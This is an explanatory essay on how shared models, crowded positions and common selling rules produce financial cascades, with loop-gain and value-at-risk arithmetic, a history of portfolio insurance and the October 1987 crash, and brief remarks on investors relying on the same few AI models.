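# Financial crises driven by shared models and strategies, and what they imply for AI

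## How traders who act independently come to sell together

Several financial crises since 1987 began, or became much worse, because many institutions sold the same kinds of assets at the same time. Each firm made its own decisions, but many priced assets with similar models, held similar investments or followed similar risk limits. When prices fell, their separate sales had nearly the same effect as one very large sell order. Economists have studied such episodes for decades, and interest in them has revived now that many investors take advice from the same few AI models.

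Traders who act independently can come to sell together because they all react to the same price, and their reactions move it further. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes a similar process on the opening day of London's Millennium Bridge in June 2000, when the crowd made the bridge sway so violently that it had to close for more than 18 months. People push slightly left with one foot and slightly right with the other as they walk, and the engineers had assumed that these pushes would cancel out among a thousand people walking at random. But once the bridge moved, everyone on it adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and required a bigger adjustment. Later tests found that 156 people could cross with little trouble, but ten more made the wobble grow sharply. Danielsson and Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that arise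 or grow inside a system rather than arrive from outside, as a storm does.

### Leverage, short selling and margin calls

An investor who thinks a price fall is a mistake can usually wait it out, but some have to sell even if they believe the asset is already too cheap. The economist Hayne Leland discusses these forced sales in Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a review for a UK government project on computer trading. A forced sale barely affects the market if it results from one firm's own problems. Forced selling is dangerous when a general fall in prices triggers it, because many firms then have to sell at once, which pushes prices down again.

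The most common reason independent traders sell together is that they have borrowed money. Leverage is total assets divided by the owner's capital, so a fund that holds $100 of assets, with $10 of its own money and $90 of debt, has leverage of 10. A 1% rise in the value of the assets earns the fund 10% on its capital, but a 10% fall loses all of it.

Lenders protect themselves by requiring margin, the part of a position that the borrower must pay for with its own money. When a price fall reduces that part, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a borrower that cannot meet it at once has to sell. Leland points out that low margin requirements make this worse, because a smaller price fall is enough to trigger the sale and the sale is larger. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, require very little margin. At the time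 of the review, a $1 million position in US stock-index futures required margin of about 8%, which amounts to leverage of more than 12.

Short selling is a way to profit from a falling price. The short seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. Traders often do this to hedge, and Brunnermeier and Oehmke mention short positions that offset the risk in options, convertible bonds or the market as a whole. Short sellers lose money when the price rises, and a margin call then forces them to buy. So when a fund that owns one asset and has shorted a similar one exits both positions, it pushes the first price down and the second up, which hurts every other fund with the same pair of positions. In the market turmoil of March 2020, hedge funds had to unwind $90 billion of one such trade, between US government bonds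 and their futures, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national regulators.

### Liquidity and price impact

The damage from a forced sale depends on who is available to buy. An asset is liquid if its holder can sell it quickly without moving its price much. A trade's price impact is the change in price it causes.

Pritsker (1997), in *Liquidity risk and positive feedback*, distinguishes two groups of buyers. Market-makers are dealers who continuously quote prices and hold what they buy only briefly, expecting to sell it to another customer soon. Value investors buy because the price has dropped below what they think the asset is worth. On an ordinary day, the market-makers provide the liquidity. Under stress, other customers may not appear, so the market-makers withdraw and liquidity depends on the value investors. An estimate of liquidity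 based on quiet days will therefore be wrong for periods of stress.

Value investors hesitate to buy because they cannot see why the seller is selling. A falling price might be a bargain, or it might reflect bad news that someone else heard first. Leland gives an example in which investors did not have this doubt. In October 1988 the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone operator NTT in a single day. Everyone knew who was selling and that the motive was privatization, and the price hardly moved.

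### Selling that causes more selling

A fund with 100 of assets and 10 of capital has leverage of 10. If it must keep its leverage at 10 and the price of its assets falls by 1%, its capital drops to 9 and it has to sell 9 of assets to repay debt. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) uses balance-sheet arithmetic of this sort to show the effect of a fixed leverage target.

| | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
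|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| After a 1% fall in price | 99 | 90 | 9 | 11 |
| After selling 9 and repaying debt | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10 |

A fund with leverage L sells L − 1 times what it has just lost, so at a leverage of 10, a loss of 1 leads to a sale of 9. After a gain of 1, the same fund borrows and buys 9 more.

Nobody has to keep leverage constant, and households do not. When house prices drop, a family with a mortgage lets its leverage rise and stays in the house. But in the US data for 1963 to 2006 that Adrian and Shin examined, commercial banks' leverage was often close to constant. The leverage of securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, was procyclical, meaning that it rose as their assets grew and fell as their assets shrank. A price fall therefore made them sell even more than the table implies.

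In a perfectly liquid market the story would end with the sale of 9. In a real one the sale pushes the price down, the fund and others like it take a second loss, and they sell again. Suppose that each round of selling produces a further fall equal to a fraction k of the fall before it. An initial fall d then grows to

d + kd + k²d + k³d + … = d / (1 − k).

The fraction k is the loop gain. The total fall is twice the initial one at k = 0.5 and five times the initial one at k = 0.8. Kohli (2026) derives the same formula in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* and checks it by simulating successive rounds. At k = 0.95, the simulated fall was 19.89 times the initial one, against 20 in theory. At k = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell or someone outside the loop buys.

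What sets k? Tepper and Borowiecki (2014), in *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability*, model a market with leveraged investors, who borrow as much as their lenders allow, and unleveraged ones, who buy more as the price falls. Rearranged, their condition for a stable market is that k stays below 1, where

k = (L − 1) × H / (e × A).

Here L is leverage, H is the value of the leveraged investors' holdings, A is the value of everyone else's, and e is the percentage by which everyone else increases the amount they want to own when the price drops by 1%. In a market worth 100 where e is 1, if funds with leverage of 10 hold 5, k is 45/95, or about 0.47, and any initial fall nearly doubles. If they hold 10, k reaches 1. Their own capital is then 1% of the market, the threshold that Tepper and Borowiecki report. With leverage of 2, they would need capital worth 25% of the market for k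 to reach 1.

So k rises when more holders follow the same rule, when they borrow more, and when the market is thinner, with fewer other investors or slower ones to buy. *When panic makes you blind* (2018) describes the same dependence for institutions that must follow similar risk rules. Their coordinated trades in illiquid assets feed back on prices, and the strength of this feedback depends on leverage and diversification. Volatility rises sharply near the threshold. In one of Pritsker's simulations, a small increase in price-driven selling there raised price volatility about 3,000-fold. The threshold came sooner when some of the value investors had only public information, because they interpreted falling prices as bad news.

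Any single value of k may be unreliable. k tends to rise during a crisis, because buyers hold back and lenders often ask for more margin. The formula can also overstate cascades, because it assumes that price impact is proportional to the size of the sale. Kohli's main model follows research in which impact grows only with the square root of the amount sold, so each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. Cascades in that model limit themselves, and none became explosive within the range of conditions that Kohli considered realistic. The formula is therefore useful for identifying what makes a market fragile, but it does not reliably predict how far prices will fall.

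### Value-at-risk

Investors who haven't borrowed may also have to sell. Some follow hedging rules that require sales as prices drop, and some use stop-loss orders, which sell a position once it has lost a set amount. Many institutions also limit their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a given period. *Value at Risk (A)* (Glasserman, 1999) defines a one-day 99% VaR as the loss that a portfolio has only a 1% chance of exceeding by the next day.

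Menkens's *Introduction to Value at Risk* gives a formula for VaR when daily price changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It multiplies the size of the position by its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) and by a fixed number for the chosen probability, which is about 2.33 for 1%. A $100 million position with daily volatility of 1% therefore has a one-day 99% VaR of about $2.3 million. Its owner should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

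*Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* (Hendricks, 1996) cites a large body of evidence that extreme price moves are more common than the bell curve predicts. Volatility also has to be estimated from past data, and the result depends a good deal on how many days are included. For one portfolio of currencies that Hendricks followed from 1983 to 1994, a VaR based on the last 50 days changed rapidly, while one based on 1,250 days barely changed. If the estimate of volatility rises from 1% to 2%, the VaR of the $100 million position doubles to about $4.7 million even though the owner has not traded, and an owner with a limit of $2.3 million has to sell half.

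A deeper objection to value at risk is that traders' own bets affect the market. Hopper, in *Value at Risk*, explains the measure by imagining that the market spins a roulette wheel each day and that analysts work out what is on the wheel from earlier spins. Bets do not change a roulette wheel, though, and Danielsson and Shin reply, in effect, that markets are closer to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

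### Shared models, shared positions and shared constraints

Danielsson and Shin also quote a 2000 passage from *The Economist*, which complained that "lots of banks have similar investments and similar VAR models" and so receive the signal to sell together. This is a fair summary of the worry, but it combines three separate things. Similar investments are a shared position, similar VaR models are a shared model, and the rule that a bank must sell when its VaR gets too high is a shared constraint. Any of them can exist without the others, as some invented cases show.

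Suppose twelve banks lend to fruit growers in twelve different valleys, and all of them rely on one company's harvest forecast. The forecast leaves out a fungus, and the banks all lose money in the same summer because they shared a model, even though they have no borrower in common and no rule forces them to sell anything. A second forecast from someone with different data and assumptions would have helped.

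Suppose eight funds own one shipping company's bonds for different reasons. One likes the interest rate, another is optimistic about world trade, and a third is copying an index. When one of them needs cash and sells, the other seven take a loss. This is a shared position, also called crowding. More varied models would not help, because the funds already had different reasons for buying. The funds would be safer if they knew how crowded the bonds were and held less of them or borrowed less against them. Links through shared holdings are easy to miss. The review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) reports work by Cont and Schaanning on banks' portfolios, in which many pairs of institutions had no holdings in common but were connected through a third that overlapped with both.

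Finally, thirty university endowments have charters that require them to cut their shareholdings by a fifth whenever the endowment drops 10% below its peak. They employ different advisers and own different shares, but a broad market fall of 10% makes all thirty sell in the same week, whatever the advisers think. The remedy is to change the constraint by giving the endowments different thresholds, more time to sell or a bigger cushion. Similarly, in Kohli's simulations of automated wealth management, spreading clients over more AI providers left the worst market-wide selling almost unchanged, while a package that varied the selling rules, slowed the trades and added a circuit breaker cut it by 63%.

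Real crises usually mix the three. A popular model leads many firms into the same position, and then a margin rule makes them leave it together. Blaming the models for the whole sequence can lead to a remedy that would have made no difference. An analysis of each episode needs to establish what the institutions shared, what forced them to sell, and whether a greater variety of models would have prevented it. The last question requires a judgment about events that never happened, but the answer is probably no if the sellers would have had to sell whatever their models predicted.

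## Portfolio insurance before the 1987 crash

Large American investors, mostly pension funds, used portfolio insurance in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. It was a trading rule rather than a policy from an insurance company. A fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose, in amounts that a computer calculated from options theory. By October 1987 these programs covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate that month's crash.

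### From option theory to a product

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset on a future date at a fixed price, called the strike price. A fund that owns a share and a put on it with a strike price of $100 will have at least $100 on that date, however far the share falls. If the share rises, the fund keeps the gain, minus the price of the put.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. Robert Merton helped refine the reasoning behind it, which MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity*. Under certain assumptions, a trader can earn exactly what an option would have earned by continually adjusting a mix of shares and cash. The option must then cost the same as the mix, because otherwise traders would buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

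Black and Scholes used the copy only to work out a price. Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, realized that a fund could use the copy instead of buying the put. He had the idea on a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post. This was useful because suitable puts were hard to find. Even in 1987, exchanges offered index options for nine months at most and at only a few strike prices (Abken, *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*). *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) traces the term "portfolio insurance", in this sense, to a paper Leland published in 1980.

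The Los Angeles Times' *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’* (1987) describes how portfolio insurance became a business. John O'Brien, who developed products for a brokerage firm, heard Leland and his colleague Mark Rubinstein present the idea at a Berkeley symposium in 1979. O'Brien's employer found it too complex, so the three men founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR), which opened in Los Angeles in February 1981 with O'Brien as its only full-time employee. Three clients signed up that June with $25 million between them. Business stayed slow until March 1984, when the Manville company put its whole $350 million pension fund into an LOR program.

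By January 1983, Kidder Peabody and Wilshire were already selling versions of the product under other brand names, with the same basic method. Bruce Jacobs, who worked on pension investments at the insurer Prudential, noted this in an internal memo that month, *Portfolio Insulation* (Jacobs 1983). J. P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan followed. LOR, a small firm, also licensed its system to other firms. In 1987 it managed $6 billion itself and its licensees managed another $24 billion, together about half of an industry total that the Los Angeles Times put at $61 billion.

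Most of the growth in portfolio insurance came shortly before the crash. In June 1986, O'Brien told a conference that only about 2% of the institutional market used the strategy (Ring 1986). The amount insured grew more than fourfold during 1987. Shiller, who regarded portfolio insurance as partly a fad, searched a database of business periodicals and found no more than six articles a year on it up to 1985, then 41 in 1986 and 36 in 1987 before the crash.

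Sellers marketed portfolio insurance confidently. Aetna, an LOR licensee, called its version "guaranteed equity management". According to a 1997 article by Burr, one of Aetna's managers said in an advertisement that a client who chose a floor of 0% would never have to explain losses to its pension committee. The article was about a book by Jacobs, who had become the strategy's most persistent critic. At the 1986 conference, Jacobs complained that sellers illustrated the benefits with periods when shares had done badly. O'Brien replied with a study by Leland in which an insured strategy beat an uninsured one by more than a percentage point a year over 55 years, after trading costs.

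Pension funds that believed they could sell quickly felt safe holding more shares. The Presidential Task Force concluded that this extra buying helped push prices up in 1987. Portfolio insurance thus increased the holdings that it would later require funds to sell.

### How to copy a put

Abken gives the formula for the mix that copies a share plus a put. If interest rates are zero, it is

S + P = S × N(d) + K × N(v − d),

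where v = σ√T and d = ln(S/K)/v + v/2.

S is the share price, P the price of the put, K the strike, σ the yearly volatility and T the number of years left. N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. The first term on the right is the amount to hold in shares, so N(d) is the number of shares. The second is the amount to hold in cash, which in practice meant Treasury bills.

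Suppose the strike is $100, the put has a year to run and volatility is 20%. When the share price is also $100, v is 0.2 and d is 0.1, so N(d) is 0.54. The fund holds 0.54 of a share, worth $54, and $54 in cash. The total of $108 is the price of one share plus $8 for the put. The next table gives the mix at other share prices, with a full year to run.

| Share price | Shares held | Value of shares | Cash | Total |
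|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 0.72 | $79.0 | $35.3 | $114.3 |
| $100 | 0.54 | $54.0 | $54.0 | $108.0 |
| $90 | 0.33 | $30.1 | $73.5 | $103.6 |
| $80 | 0.15 | $12.4 | $88.8 | $101.2 |

If the price drops from $100 to $90, the fund has to cut its holding from 0.54 of a share to 0.33 by selling about $18 of stock. The fund ends up with only cash, $100 of it, if the price keeps falling, and with one whole share if the price rises far enough.

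The fund loses the $8 gradually by selling low and buying high, rather than paying it to anyone as a premium. If it sells a fifth of a share at $90 and buys it back at $100, it loses about $2, and a choppy year has many such reversals.

### From one fund to the whole market

A sale of $18 is about 17% of a $108 portfolio. If investors sold the same share of $60 billion to $90 billion in insured stock after a 10% fall in the market, they would sell $10 billion to $15 billion. The Presidential Task Force found that a typical program called for selling somewhat more, over 20% of the portfolio, and so put the total at $12 billion or more. Its figures imply that the whole New York Stock Exchange traded about $8 billion of shares on October 14, 1987, which was a busy day.

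The required sales also grow as the end date approaches. With three months left instead of a year, the same fall from $100 to $90 requires selling about $33 of stock. Jacobs noted in 1983 that clients usually chose a calendar year as the protection period, and a program on that schedule had less than three months left by mid-October.

The danger may have come from the wish for a floor under a portfolio's value, rather than from the formula used to maintain it. Some portfolio insurers held shares in proportion to the gap between the portfolio's value and its floor, a simpler rule that Grossman (1987) describes in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*. This rule needs no option theory, but it also requires selling when prices fall. Shiller argued that a manager with the same goal but no knowledge of the theory would have traded in roughly the same way. In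 his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors had some kind of stop-loss policy, while 5.5% used portfolio insurance.

Although LOR's system was a shared model, the shared constraint mattered more. More varied formulas would have changed the timing and size of the sales, but any fund that trades to keep its portfolio above a floor has to sell when prices fall. The theory's main contribution was probably to make the old habit of selling as prices fell respectable enough for pension funds to adopt on a large scale.

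### Why insurers sold futures

Most insurers sold stock-index futures instead of their clients' shares. A fund that sells futures against its shares loses on one what it gains on the other, so it is in the same position as a fund that has moved into cash. Exchanges introduced these contracts in 1982, and they were much cheaper to trade than shares. *Market Index Futures Contracts*, an article written before one of the first contracts opened, put the expected commission at $60 on about $50,000 of stock, 13% of the cost of buying and selling a similar portfolio of shares.

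Portfolio insurers also traded futures rather than shares because of how pension funds divided the work. The funds employed other managers to pick their shares, and several large portfolio insurers had permission to trade only futures.

Insurers who sold futures still depended on buyers in the stock market. When heavy selling pushes futures below the value of the underlying shares, traders known as index arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings the two prices back together. Grossman warned before the crash that insurers' futures sales would lead to share sales in this way.

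### Two assumptions that depend on other traders

*Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) identified continuous price movements and low trading costs as conditions that every portfolio insurance program needed.

Continuous prices matter because the fund has to sell as the price falls. If it sells in small steps between $100 and $90, it gets about $95 per share on average. If the price jumps straight to $90, the fund sells at $90 and ends up about $1 short of the total in the table. A jump from $100 to $80 is far worse, because the fund's 0.54 of a share and $54 in cash are then worth $97 together, which is below its floor before it has made a single trade. *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance* (Rubinstein, 1985) had defined true portfolio insurance as a position with no chance of a loss, which a copied put can't guarantee if prices jump.

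Trading costs limited how often insurers could trade. MacKenzie and Bamford point out that continuous trading would be infinitely expensive if each trade cost anything at all. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that insurers therefore ran their models from time to time and traded in batches. Trading in fewer batches saved money but left the fund more exposed to a sudden price move.

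Both assumptions are reasonable for one fund in a large market. They fail when many funds follow the strategy, because the funds' sales then move the price. Each sale gets a worse price than the model assumes, which is a trading cost, and if buyers hold back, the price drops in jumps. Volatility also rises, which makes protection more expensive. In the example above, the put costs $8 at a volatility of 20% but $12 at 30%. MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes its assumptions less true.

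Insured shares were only about 2% of the US stock market. If all other shareholders had wanted 1% more stock for every 1% drop in price, then by the loop-gain formula, sales of insured shares would have added less than 5% to each round of a fall. But most shareholders don't respond to a fall within a day, or at all, so the outcome depended on a much smaller group with cash ready to buy stock.

### Warnings before the crash

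Jacobs warned in his 1983 memo that if many investors used the technique, "price movements would tend to snowball". At the 1986 conference, O'Brien acknowledged that users needed trading partners, and suggested that half of the institutional market could buy portfolio insurance while the other half took the opposite side of the trades. But nothing committed the other half to buy when the insured investors needed to sell.

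In a paper for a June 1987 conference, Grossman, then an economist at Princeton, asked how potential buyers would know that they would be needed. Suppose many investors want to get out of shares before prices fall by more than 25%. If they all buy traded puts, the price of those puts rises sharply. Some investors see that protection is expensive and decide to go without. People with spare capital can also see from the price that they will be able to make money by buying in a fall. If the same investors copy the put instead, they buy no puts today, and nobody can tell from prices how much they plan to sell.

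His model has three dates. On the first, some fraction of investors adopts portfolio insurance, and a group he calls market timers decides how much capital to keep free. On the second, news arrives and the insurers trade. By the third, the price has returned to the level the news justifies. The market timers can profit by buying at the second date, but only with money they haven't already committed to investments such as mortgages.

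If the market timers know how many investors have insurance, they set aside enough capital to keep the stock price fairly steady. If they don't know but puts are trading, they can infer it from the price of the puts. If puts were too cheap for the amount of insurance planned, investors who want insurance would buy them instead of replicating them through trading, and the price would rise. Without traded puts, the timers have to guess. In Grossman's example, nobody has insurance half the time, and most investors have it the other half. The timers set aside a middling amount of capital, which goes unused in the first case and is far too small in the second.

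Grossman said that portfolio insurance was useful, and he did not predict a crash. He allowed that it might not have raised volatility at all and that the problem he described might never arise. He also saw a possible safeguard. If adoption changed slowly, market timers could infer how widespread it was from the size of recent price swings. But the insured total was more than quadrupling that year, which left them little time to learn.

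Grossman thought that insurers had good reason to announce their trades in advance, since they were not acting on secret information. Kidder Peabody had begun to do this for LOR, under the name "sunshine trading", but it did not announce everything because that might have broken exchange rules against prearranged deals. Grossman suggested that exchanges also display the total of all orders to sell if prices fell, so that buyers could see the selling before it began.

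On October 12, 1987, a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported critics' fears that in a falling market, portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson).

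## The crash of October 1987 and the dispute over its cause

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8%. Portfolio insurers sold heavily that Monday in 1987, but economists and regulators have never agreed on how much of the fall their sales caused.

### Wednesday to Friday

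Two pieces of news started the decline on Wednesday, October 14. At 8:30 a.m. the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than investors expected. The dollar fell, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10% for the first time in two years, which made shares less attractive. The same morning, members of a House committee filed a bill to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. Shares in likely takeover targets, which had led the market up for years, collapsed. The Dow lost 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday.

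Nicholas Brady chaired the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, whose findings are usually called the Brady report. The task force could trace who sold from the exchanges' trading records. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of stock on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion or more that their formulas required. In one extreme case, a client that had followed its program exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

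A few mutual fund groups also had a backlog of shares to sell. They owed Friday's closing price to customers who cashed in that day, and those withdrawals exceeded the funds' share sales by $750 million. Hedge funds and other active traders could estimate roughly how much the insurers and mutual funds still had to sell, so they had a reason to sell first and buy back later at a lower price. On Friday these traders sold $1.4 billion of shares and bought $1.1 billion.

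### Monday, October 19

London's market was down 10% by midday, before New York had opened. On the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist was responsible for keeping trade in each share orderly. Many specialists delayed the start of trading in their shares because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. At 10:00 a.m., 95 companies that made up 30% of the S&P 500 index's value had not started trading, according to figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Carlson cites.

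The published index still used Friday's prices for these companies, so shares looked much more expensive than futures, which had opened on time. Index arbitrageurs ordered sales of shares at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the shares finally opened, the arbitrageurs found they had sold for much less than expected, and they rushed to buy futures at about 10:50. Share prices then rose for an hour.

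Sales by portfolio insurers ended the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. the Dow dropped from 2,140 to 1,950. The pressure on futures reached the stock market in two ways. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold $1.7 billion of shares over the day. Insurers that had permission to sell shares switched to selling them directly, and one institution sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Shortly after 1:00 p.m., news services reported that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible trading halt, and some traders sold because they feared a halt would trap them.

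By 2:00 p.m. the exchange's automated order system was running so late that arbitrageurs began to withdraw. They had been selling shares and were among the main buyers of futures, so as they left, futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. This gap frightened people who might otherwise have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738. S&P 500 futures ended the day 29% lower.

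A handful of firms did much of the selling. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares traded on the exchange. In the futures market, three insurers sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion. Insurers as a group sold $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the volume, not counting trades by the floor's own dealers. According to Leland's review for Foresight, insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much as they did, and the trader at his own firm, LOR, said that placing all the required orders would send the futures market to zero.

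### Margin calls and the Federal Reserve

By Monday night the crash was threatening the payment system. Each day, a futures clearinghouse collects money from those who have lost and pays it to those who have gained. Monday's margin calls, the demands for this money, were about ten times their usual size. The clearinghouse collected before it paid, so even a firm whose gains matched its losses had to find cash for the losses first. The Chicago banks that handled these payments were nervous because the sums exceeded their lending limits. On Tuesday two New York investment banks had to wait until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion that the clearinghouse owed them, and false rumors spread that the clearinghouse was about to fail.

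Before the markets opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve issued a one-sentence statement affirming "its readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". It also supplied enough money to push the overnight interest rate from over 7.5% to about 7%. Its officials telephoned the big New York banks to encourage them to keep lending to securities firms. Citicorp's loans to such firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million. Carlson judges that without such credit some firms would have missed their margin payments. Any one bank had good reason to cut its lending, but if all had done so, they would have forced another wave of sales.

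The Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour on Tuesday and then fell again. The New York Stock Exchange had barred brokers from using its automated system for their own index arbitrage, so little now connected the stock and futures markets. Futures fell 27% between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended futures trading. The Dow gained 125 points over the next 45 minutes and lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The market began to recover that afternoon as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed 102 points up.

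### The case against a cascade

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms put much of the blame on portfolio insurers. It estimated that their formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over these few days, more than any trading system could absorb without a dramatic fall in prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a very different account the same month.

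The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) tested what it called the cascade theory, in which portfolio insurers' futures sales and index arbitrage drive each other in a downward spiral. CFTC staff compared the timing of trades and price changes within each day. Portfolio insurers sold futures throughout October 19, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the weakest prices. Index arbitrage accounted for only about 6% of the shares traded. On October 26 the Dow fell 157 points with no reported arbitrage and closed only 55 points above its level after the crash. If forced sales alone had pushed prices down, prices should have recovered when the sales stopped. The CFTC concluded that "a massive change in investors' perceptions" had set off the selling.

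This is good evidence against a mechanical spiral that runs through arbitrage, but weaker evidence that insurers did not matter. The CFTC pointed out that other computerized sales of shares exceeded arbitrage sales in every half hour after 10:00 a.m. on Monday. But according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, most of those other sales came from portfolio insurers who had given up on futures. The timing doesn't settle much either, since traders who expect a large sale can push the price down before it happens.

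Another objection was that the insurers sold too little to cause the crash. Leland and Rubinstein pointed out in 1988 that the insurers' sales on October 19 came to only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. If those sales made prices fall by 20%, other investors must have been willing to buy only 0.01% more stock for each 1% drop in price. According to Leland's later review, standard theory predicts that they would buy about 17% more, so the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by only about 0.01%. Leland and Rubinstein had an obvious interest in the answer, but the economist Merton Miller made a similar argument.

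### How a small amount of hedging can cause a crash

Two years later, Leland helped to answer his own objection in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990), which dropped the assumption that investors know what shares are worth regardless of the price. In the paper's model, some investors have information about future values, and the others try to infer it from the price. Because a fall usually means that someone has sold on bad news, the less-informed investors lower their estimate of what shares are worth, and a price 10% lower no longer looks like a bargain. This alone makes the market much less liquid than standard theory suggests.

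Portfolio insurers then sell because the price has fallen. They have no news, but other investors can't tell and take their sales as more bad news. Buyers hold back, the price drops further, and the insurers have to sell again.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce a sudden jump. Suppose buyers take only 0.05% of the market's shares for each 1% fall in price. Insurers sell nothing during the first 1% of a fall, then sell faster and faster, and stop once they have sold 0.90% of all shares. The table compares a day when bad news leads other investors to sell 0.05% of all shares with a day when they sell 0.15%.

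| Fall in price | Buyers take | Insurers sell | Total sales, milder news | Total sales, worse news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 3% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.75% |
| 19% | 0.95% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.05% |
| 21% | 1.05% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.05% |

After the milder news, the price settles 1% lower, where purchases match sales. After the worse news, sales exceed purchases until the price has fallen by 21%. Without the insurers, it would have fallen by 3%. The problem arises in the middle of the table, between falls of 5% and 10%, where insurers sell 0.09% of the market for each further 1% drop and buyers take only 0.05%, a loop gain of 1.8.

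Krause, in *Hedging and market crashes*, adds that reversing the news does not restore the old price. In the example, if the news improved from the worse case to the milder one after the crash, the price would recover only to 19% below its starting level, because buyers and sellers are in balance again at that price. This weakens the CFTC's argument, which relies on the lack of a rebound.

Gennotte and Leland's explanation depends on buyers not knowing that sales were forced. In an example with realistic numbers, they found that forced sales would move the price almost 99% less if buyers knew. Leland's review for Foresight describes big pension funds that had money to spend on October 19 but did nothing because they feared that the sellers knew something they didn't. But ignorance can't fully explain the crash, because the active traders who saw the insurers' backlog on Friday sold ahead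 of it. Publicity about forced sales helps only if enough of the people who hear of them are willing to buy and hold.

The model shows that insurers could have caused a crash of this size. It can't show that they did.

### Other countries and other investors

Most stock markets had little or no portfolio insurance, and they crashed too. In 1988, the finance professor Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20% in October 1987. The American fall was among the smallest. The best predictor of a country's loss was how closely its market usually followed world share prices, rather than how its exchange organized trading.

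The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms replied, in effect, that other markets were following New York. This is partly right. London, for example, had missed Friday's trading because of a hurricane, so part of its fall on Monday morning was a delayed reaction to Friday's losses in New York. But it is hard to see why American portfolio insurance would hurt other countries more than the United States. Roll's comparison is the best reason to doubt that portfolio insurance caused most of the crash.

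In his survey after the crash, Shiller also asked investors to rate the importance of ten news stories and let them add others. The takeover bill was not on the list, and only three of 284 institutions and none of 605 individuals added it. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions had thought or talked about the 1929 crash in the few days before October 19. Shiller concluded that many people sold because prices were falling and they wondered whether a major crash had begun.

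People are not always good at explaining their decisions, and a survey gives a small investor the same weight as a fund selling $1 billion. Still, Shiller's results suggest that many more people sold as prices fell than had portfolio insurance. That could explain how the crash spread to countries with no portfolio insurers. It also makes it harder to tell how much of the damage the insurers caused.

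### An estimate of the insurers' share

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates how much selling by portfolio insurers contributed to the crash. They sold $13.75 billion over four trading days, $10.48 billion in futures and $3.27 billion in shares, which was 0.63% of the value of the stock market. Under the common assumption that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%, these sales explain a fall of 0.63%.

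Their own calculation for 1987 starts from a sample of more than 400,000 large orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005. In a typical mid-sized share, selling 1% of a day's trading volume lowered the price by about 0.05%.

1. Insurers sold 66.8% of a normal day's combined volume in shares and futures. At 0.05% for each 1%, that gives 3.3%.
2. Daily trading in the whole market, adjusted for inflation, was 792 times as large as in the typical share. The method multiplies the effect by the cube root of this, 9.25, which gives 30.9%.
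3. The market was less volatile than a single share, which reduces the effect by a factor of 0.59, to 18.3%. Because each loss applies to a price that has already fallen, the total fall is about 17%.

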